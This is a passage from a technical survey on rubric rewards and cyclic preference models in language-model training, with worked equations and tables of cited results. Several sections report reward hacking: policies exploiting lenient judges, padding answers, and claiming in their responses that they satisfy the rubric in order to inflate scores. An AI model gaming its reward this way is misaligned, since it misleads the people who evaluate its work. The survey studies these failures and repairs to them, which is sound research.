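wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. A response therefore earns credit for each good feature it has and each flaw it avoids.

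Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to advising them to ask a doctor or pharmacist, 3 to explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and −2 to recommending a dose without knowing their medical history. A short response that meets only the first criterion and avoids the flaw scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A longer response meets both positive criteria and avoids the flaw, but falsely claims that coffee cancels the effect on blood pressure. It scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0 because no criterion covers coffee.

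In this case the judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left something out. A careless judge could cause a different error. If the short response added "keep an eye on your blood pressure" to its advice to ask a doctor, and the judge accepted this as the explanation, the response would also score 1.0. A better judge would fix this error but not the omission in the rubric.

### From rules to rubrics

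Rubric rewards grew out of attempts to train chatbots on explicit rules. One early example was DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). Its training used a second reward model to detect broken rules, which required people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations. Constitutional AI replaced much of this human work with a language model's judgements, but its principles were general, such as choosing the less harmful response, so the model had to decide what counted as harmful.

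Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote much narrower rules at OpenAI. They broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. The reward was

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ⋯

where each φ (phi) is a feature of the response, such as one of these probabilities. To set the weights, they generated responses with known faults and fitted the weights so that better responses scored higher. They labelled only 518 responses by hand, to refine the instructions for the grading model.

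The resulting model achieved an F1 score of 97.1 for safety and usefulness combined, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety judgements, which refused too many harmless requests. The gain was smaller over a model trained only to be helpful, which scored 95.8. The method also depended heavily on the grading model. The smallest grader marked 43.8% of statements correctly and the largest 93.6%.

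*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the criteria specific to each prompt and used them as the whole reward. Language models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, usually working from a reference answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried both a weighted sum of separate marks for each criterion and a single mark from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The single mark worked best overall.

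### What rubrics offer

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first. A doctor who disagrees with the dose can find that line and change it, whereas in a reward model the same mistake would be spread over billions of parameters.

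Explicit criteria also give designers more control. When Mu and colleagues asked people to rank responses to messages about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem in human comparisons often means collecting new data, whereas a designer using written criteria can rewrite a rule.

The main evidence that rubrics improve training comes from comparisons with a judge that gives a single score without a rubric. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In every row, the judge gave each response one score from 1 to 10 during training.

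| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Rubrics added 8.1 percentage points without a reference answer and 4.2 when both methods could use one. HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, which may favour models trained this way. However, the best rubric method also improved accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics helped small judges most, which matters because training needs very many judgements.

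Rubrics can be useful even when a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric rewards with automatic checks worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

### When the judge is wrong

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, published a study of how policies exploit rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. They used a weak verifier (the judge that supplies the reward), GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the rest of the training the same.

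A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the gold evaluator. The panel scored the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
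|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

These are shares of new credits, so 65% means that by the end of training under the weak verifier, most of the apparent improvement between one check and the next was false, not that most of the total reward was. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

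The false credits reduced quality on a separate test. With the weak verifier, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.6%.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

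The panel can also be wrong. The strong verifier's marks matched those of medical experts about as well as the panel members' marks did, so some of the credits it gave that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak verifier matched the experts less well, and panel errors would not easily explain why its rate of rejected credits kept rising.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly by editing responses. It took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. For example, if a criterion required a question about where the patient lives, a response could earn credit with only a statement that guidelines vary by region.

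A policy can also learn to claim that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a science model trained first to imitate answers that a stronger model had written to satisfy the rubrics, and then on rubric rewards. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses for referring to the rubric or praising their own correctness or structure. When the same judge rescored the flagged responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. When the first training stage was on-policy distillation instead, only 1.7% of responses were flagged, and the score barely changed.

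For ordinary judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward, by contrast, kept rising to the end under the weak verifier. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it cannot detect anything the rubric leaves out.

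### When the rubric leaves something out

To find omissions, the researchers compared the model's responses to 500 prompts before and after medical training with the strong verifier. The three panel members chose between each pair of responses, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

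This reversal separates omissions from judging errors because each comparison changes only one thing. When the verifier and the panel mark the same response against the same rubric, they can disagree only about whether it meets the criteria. When the panel compares the same two responses with and without the rubric, the judges are equally capable both times, so a change in their preference probably reflects a difference between what the rubric rewards and what they otherwise consider a good answer.

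The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer responses contained more claims, including more false ones, as in the ibuprofen example.

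The rubrics did little to discourage this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could be wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This resembles the result in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where optimisation reduces whatever the proxy omits, though these rubrics did include some penalties.

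The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers worded the instructions for judging without a rubric. They told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter responses. No people compared the responses, and each setting had only one training run.

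A test with HealthBench's rubrics found the same disagreement, but less often. Among prompts where both sets of judgements had a clear winner, scoring with the rubric favoured the trained model while judges without it favoured the untrained one in 33% of cases, compared with 70% for the original rubrics. This difference may arise because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. However, the policy had also had less opportunity to exploit gaps in HealthBench's rubrics because it had not trained on them.

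### How the marks add up

A rubric can include the right criteria and still reward the wrong answer, because a weighted sum lets many easy points make up for missing an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this causes much of the problem. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was measured with HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, and appropriateness with separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores.

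| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. One trained model answered a message saying only "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. Shorter responses hardly helped. The drop in appropriateness shrank by about a third when the same criteria, word for word, were put into groups that earned credit only if the response met every criterion in the group.

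Grouping the three criteria in the ibuprofen example would lower the short response's score from 0.7 to 0, because it misses one of the three. The longer response would still score 1.0, because no criterion covers the false claim. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group. A response that commits the failure, such as delaying urgent care, loses the group's credit whatever else it contains.

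The researchers also showed that a designer can look for bad incentives before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test had almost no effect. Under ProRubric, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 2.2 points, and recommending the needless test lowered it by 5.8.

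Even with ProRubric, appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credits still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the reward. The problem did not appear in creative and other writing tasks, where training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not explain why. The medical rubrics were still useful as a source of guidance, since a model that simply imitated answers from RubricHub reached 66.3.

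### Repairs tried in 2026

Several other repairs try to make a rubric harder to exploit, the simplest by varying the criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every training step, so that no single shortcut would always raise the score. They scored all the responses to a prompt against the same reduced rubric, which kept the comparison fair. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator.

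Late in training, dropout raised the gold score by up to 3.0 points on medical prompts and 7.0 on science prompts. Most of this gain came from limiting a decline. On science prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model without dropout peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600, while the model with 50% dropout peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4%. The peaks differed by only 2.3 points in science and 0.3 in medicine. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have done better than one who used dropout and kept going. Dropout is still useful when developers cannot run gold evaluations often enough to find the peak, and it needs no extra calls to the judge.

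Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the gold score further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the policy's responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because those were the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

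Another approach is to find and fix gaps in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write a response that met every criterion but contained a serious defect. If an independent judge confirmed the defect, another model revised the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeated for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric required only that the response name Paris as the capital of France, so a response that placed Paris in Asia earned full marks. The revised rubric also required the correct location.

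Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine tests, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The average number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria. Policies trained on these rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Of these repairs, only this one searches directly for omissions, but it finds only defects that the attacking model identifies and the judge recognises. The researchers did not track a gold score during training, so their evidence that the policies exploited the rubrics less is indirect.

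Rubrics can also change during training, as the policy's responses show which criteria are unclear. MetaRubric scores each criterion as the lowest of three marks, which measure whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewrites unclear ones. It accepts a new wording only if the change brings the marks closer to those of stronger judges and keeps the original meaning, so this process clarifies the goal without adding to it.

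On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, MetaRubric improved accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary training with a fixed judge. PubMedQA has its own answer key, so a lenient judge could not have produced this gain. MetaRubric beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single run. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of the more difficult HealthBench prompts, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary training.

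Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final rubric from the start. Its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 8.8 to only 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method. The finished rubric alone therefore did not produce the improvement, and a developer could not expect the same result from reusing it on another model. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) also intervenes during training, by grouping criteria into broader dimensions and balancing those dimensions. It does this because the total reward can rise while some dimensions get worse, as happened to accuracy in the mathematics model that learned to write short, neat, wrong answers.

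## Modelling preferences that no score can reproduce

A rubric may list dozens of criteria, but training still combines them into one number per response, which puts the responses in a single order. People's preferences don't always fit such an order. Someone looking for a flat might prefer the first to the second for its size, the second to the third for its rent, and the third to the first for its location. General preference models can represent this cycle because they don't assign each option an overall score.

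### Why scores rule out cycles

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible with one score per answer.

Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of a win, ln(P/(1 − P)). Each win in the cycle has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the log-odds around the whole cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The score differences add up to

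[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If designers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. With unequal numbers, the ranking depends on which pair people compared most often.

The log-odds around a loop of comparisons can fail to add up to zero even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits log-odds into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they cannot, and points out that preferences with a cyclic part may still be transitive. In an earlier example, A beat B 55% of the time, B beat C 90% and A beat C 60%. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.41, or about 2.0. There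 was no cycle, because A beat both others, yet the Bradley-Terry model ranked B first. A model that can represent the cyclic part might therefore be useful even if true cycles are rare.

### From scores to vectors

The simplest general preference model is a language model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. It can represent cyclic preferences, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, and the prediction can change when the two responses swap places.

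Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a model that avoids both problems. It reads each response once and converts it into a vector, which is a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that people prefer A to B are

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of the two possible results therefore add up to 100%, and a response compared with itself gets 50%. Bradley-Terry is the special case where A = (r(A), 1) and B = (r(B), 1), so the formula gives r(A) − r(B).

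If every vector has a length of 1, s is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three vectors 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

Here s(A over B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, and s(B over C) and s(C over A) are the same. Each win then has a probability of about 70%. Multiplying 0.866 by 0.8 gives about ln 2, which reproduces the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a part of the network that reads only the prompt sets this multiplier.

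With longer vectors, the model adds up several such products, one for each pair of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2K numbers can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among K responses. They tested models with vectors of only two to eight numbers, and fit the vectors much as developers fit Bradley-Terry scores.

### What to train for when nothing is best

In the three-answer cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always gives C. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often people prefer its answer to the other's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines the method's goal as a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

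Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in a policy's answers. Its win rates are

- against a rival that always gives A: 1/2 + (c − b)/6
- against a rival that always gives B: 1/2 + (a − c)/6
- against a rival that always gives C: 1/2 + (b − a)/6

These three rates always average 1/2, so if none of them is below 1/2, they must all equal 1/2. That requires a = b = c, so the policy must give each answer a third of the time.

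If A beat B 90% of the time and the other two results stayed the same, the policy would give C about 55% of the time and A and B about 23% each. Strengthening A raises C's share because a rival that always gives A would win more often against B, and C beats A.

If one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that answer. In the example with win rates of 55%, 90% and 60%, it would give A, whereas a policy trained on the fitted Bradley-Terry scores would learn to give B. This is a clear advantage of the general approach, provided the preference model has estimated the win rates correctly.

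The mixture is less satisfying for someone who reads only one answer, because a user who receives A would still prefer C two times out of three. The guarantee is also relative to the available answers, so a policy can meet it because all the alternatives are poor.

Developers usually look for the mixture through self-play, in which a policy competes with itself. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SPPO. In each round, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates each answer's win rate against the others. Training then aims to multiply each answer's probability by exp(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and to rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

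Suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this policy, C wins 57% of comparisons, A wins 50% and B wins 43%, so training makes C more common. Once C is common, B starts to gain, and then A does. Because the policy can keep cycling like this, the standard guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds. After T rounds, any rival's advantage over this average is at most proportional to 1/√T. But developers normally release the last policy, which may still be cycling. Raheja and Pochhi mention EGPO, a method whose last policy does converge.

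Zhang and colleagues' training method replaces the win rate with the average log-odds, which can change which answer training favours. Suppose one answer beats two rivals 75% of the time each, and another beats the first rival 99% of the time but the second only 40%. The first answer has the higher average win rate (75% against 69.5%), but the second answer has the higher average log-odds (2.1 against 1.1). An evaluator that is overconfident about a single comparison can therefore do more harm when training uses log-odds.

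### Letting the rival answer second

In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before replying. Whichever answer the leader gives in the three-answer cycle, the follower can reply with the one that beats it, so the follower wins two-thirds of the time. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes an existing method that uses this game to train both players to write preferred responses.

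Formenti and colleagues used their own version of the game to look for errors in the evaluator. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts. The follower learned to write responses that made the five models disagree about which response was better, and the leader learned to write responses that prevented this. People could then label the disputed comparisons to improve the evaluator, although Formenti and colleagues did not test this step.

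An AI judge served as the standard for whether the five models' average verdict was wrong. Training the two players raised the share of comparisons with both a wrong average verdict and strong disagreement among the models from 4.4% to 9.6%, but the overall share of wrong verdicts fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The method is therefore useful for finding errors only if developers filter by disagreement.

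A direct comparison of policies used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 500 new prompts. The AI judge preferred the leader trained on preferences to a Nash policy 54.9% of the time, and preferred the leader trained only to avoid disagreement at almost exactly the same rate. The two baselines had each trained for only 63 steps, so this is weak evidence that Stackelberg training produces better answers in general.

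### How common cycles are

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rates answers on attributes such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In a cycle, one answer might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on truthfulness, and the third might beat the first on helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices in all four sets, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

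This is a good test of whether a model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often people's overall preferences form cycles. The comparison also favours the general model by design. Any ranking of three answers gets at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so a model that gives each answer a single score can't exceed 67% accuracy. The researchers took the test comparisons from the same dataset as the training comparisons, although the pairs were different.

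Several studies have measured how often language models violate transitivity when they act as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models on UltraFeedback.

| Judge | Violations of transitivity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
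| Llama-3 (70 billion parameters) | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama-4 Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

These rates may reflect mistakes more than cyclical preferences. Suppose a judge has a perfectly consistent ranking but reports each comparison correctly only with probability q. One possible cycle requires two correct reports and one wrong one, and the reverse cycle requires two wrong and one correct. The chance of seeing a cycle among three answers is therefore

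q²(1 − q) + (1 − q)²q = q(1 − q)

Even if the true preferences contain no cycles, a judge that gets 95% of comparisons right would produce cycles in about 4.7% of triples, and one that gets 81% right would produce them in about 15.3%. Error rates of 5% to 19% could therefore explain the results from Jahan and colleagues, if the published rates are shares of all triples.

The judges' known biases make this explanation more plausible. Jahan and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers lowered accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama-4, but barely affected GPT-4o. The models with more violations were also more sensitive to order, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

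Direct comparison can also draw a judge's attention to irrelevant features. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing their content. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when judges compared answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. In another test, where the answers followed their instructions equally well, judges gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Forced choices between equally good answers can easily produce accidental cycles.

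Repeating each comparison many times helps to separate random mistakes from stable patterns. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, the lives at stake in moral dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording of each question and the order of the options. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices were too inconsistent to come from one ranking plus independent random noise. The result held when they looked at each wording and order separately.

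In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce these three choices. A mixture of rankings, which assumes that the language model follows one of several consistent rankings at random, often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did.

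The study's statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the test requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. A result of 65% would fail even though it creates no cycle, so the findings do not show how many of the inconsistencies were cycles.

A stable inconsistency can also be a mistake. City populations have a correct order, yet Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes followed a ranking that put Denver third among 50 cities and sometimes one that put it 41st. A general preference model trained on such a judge's choices would reproduce the inconsistency, whereas a single score would at least force the choices into one order. Before using a model that can represent cycles, designers need some reason to think the cycles express what people want.

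There is less evidence about people. Papers on language models usually cite Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) for the claim that human choices can form cycles. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but measured transitivity only in the judge models. Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three underlying rankings, which accounted for 59%, 26% and 15% of comparisons. The most common ranking favoured saving children and pregnant women, and the second favoured people of high status. Those answers came from many people, so the result mainly reflects disagreement between them. Such disagreement can cause cycles in pooled data even when each person is consistent.

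If a dataset asks each question only once, stable cycles in people's preferences can't be told apart from cycles caused by ordinary changes of mind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs twice repeated their choice 68% of the time, which implies that a single judgment matches a person's stable preference with probability q of about 80%. That much noise would produce cycles in 16% of triples if every pair were equally hard to judge, or about 7.5% if the best and worst answers were easier to tell apart, as Bradley-Terry implies. So a cycle rate below about 10% in human data would not be evidence of cyclical preferences unless the same people also confirmed their choices.

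### What the general model gains

General preference models have also done well on tests that involve no cyclic preferences. On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With 8 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, at 91.9% against 90.6%. Both of the general preference model's scores are the best from four vector lengths.

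The ability to represent cycles probably does not explain these gains, since a single score could in principle rank every pair in RewardBench correctly. The larger output or the prompt-dependent multiplier may have made the smaller model easier to train.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy against each preference model and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. The table shows results after three rounds, with the Bradley-Terry result first in each cell and the general model's second. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

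| Preference model and training signal | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, win rate | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2 billion parameters, log-odds | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8 billion parameters, win rate | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8 billion parameters, log-odds | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

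The general model had the higher win rate in every row, but Bradley-Terry did better in every row after correcting for length. In the last row, the policy trained with the general model wrote answers 65% longer. This looks more like exploiting judges' known bias towards long answers than matching what people want more closely.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The general model also has trouble with a common kind of preference, in which one answer is clearly best and the others form a cycle. The three vectors in the earlier example add up to zero. For any fourth answer D with a vector of two numbers, it follows that

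s(D over A) + s(D over B) + s(D over C) = 0

D therefore cannot beat all three. Longer vectors can represent this example, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there is some cycle where no additional answer can beat every member.

Their solution, published in May 2026, is to give each response both a score and a vector:

s(A over B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic product of A and B

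Suppose D has a score of 2, the other three have scores of 0, and the cyclic product lies between −0.8 and 0.8. D then beats each of the others between 77% and 94% of the time, and A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle. In tests on artificial preferences of this kind, the combined model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a general model with vectors of four numbers. A general model with vectors of two numbers failed to learn the cycles.

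The improvement was small on RewardBench 2, where evaluators pick the best of four answers. The table gives the best result for each type of model.

| Starting model | Bradley-Terry | General model | Score plus cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

At 8 billion parameters, the general model had no advantage over Bradley-Terry. The combined model gained 0.85 percentage points, but changes to its design had effects almost as large. Removing the requirement that every vector have length 1 raised the accuracy of one version by 0.58 points.

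The two parts are also less separate than the formula suggests. They separate cleanly only if the cyclic vectors average zero, but in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic part had probably captured some of the ranking, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclical people's preferences are.

The results for policy training were better. Huang and colleagues changed the weights of the two parts over time. The first round uses only the scores, at double weight, and later rounds gradually add the cycles. By the fourth round, the weights would be 1.5 for the scores and 0.5 for the cycles. With the smaller evaluator, this schedule reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43.0% when both parts had equal weight throughout. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 46.8% of comparisons, compared with 40.9% for a policy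 trained with Bradley-Terry and ordinary self-play. GPT models judged all these tests, so the gains may partly reflect those models' biases. But unlike the gains in the earlier experiments, the advantage on AlpacaEval remained after correcting for length.

### The data cost of generality

Ranking 100 answers takes only 99 score differences, but the answers form 4,950 pairs, and without a ranking each pair may need its own estimate. In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues used a toy example to show how this can make a general model less accurate. They assumed that each answer i has a true score rᵢ, that people prefer answer i to answer j with probability 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ, and that people label each pair n times.

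One estimator treats every pair separately and uses its observed win rate. The other gives each answer a score based on all its comparisons, so random errors partly cancel. With K answers, the largest error over all pairs stays below these limits with probability at least 1 − δ (delta):

separate pairs: √(ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n)

scores: √(2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / nK²)

The first limit is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 100 answers, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are about 0.25 and 0.04. With only three answers, they are within 6% of each other. Formenti and colleagues argue that larger errors could give a policy more to exploit, which would make general preference models more prone to reward hacking.

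The argument compares upper bounds, and actual errors could be much smaller than either. It also treats the general estimator as a table of unrelated win rates. The vector model shares information between comparisons because it represents each response with the same vector against every rival, so it should need an amount of data somewhere between the two. Formenti and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic and did not test whether general models are easier to exploit.

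The assumption that true scores exist also predetermines the result. In the cycle with wins of 2/3, the score estimator would converge on 50% for every pair, an error of about 0.17 that more data would not remove. The separate estimates would keep improving with more data, and the limit on their error would fall below 0.17 with more than about 86 labels per pair. Developers rarely collect close to that many labels for the same pair of answers.

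## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every person is consistent. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Pooled comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 40% lose 10. If everyone picks the answer that suits them, A wins 60% of comparisons, although its average value relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons would score A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

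Policy training can then amplify the majority's advantage. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives A 60% of the time with a KL penalty weight of λ = 1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.1.

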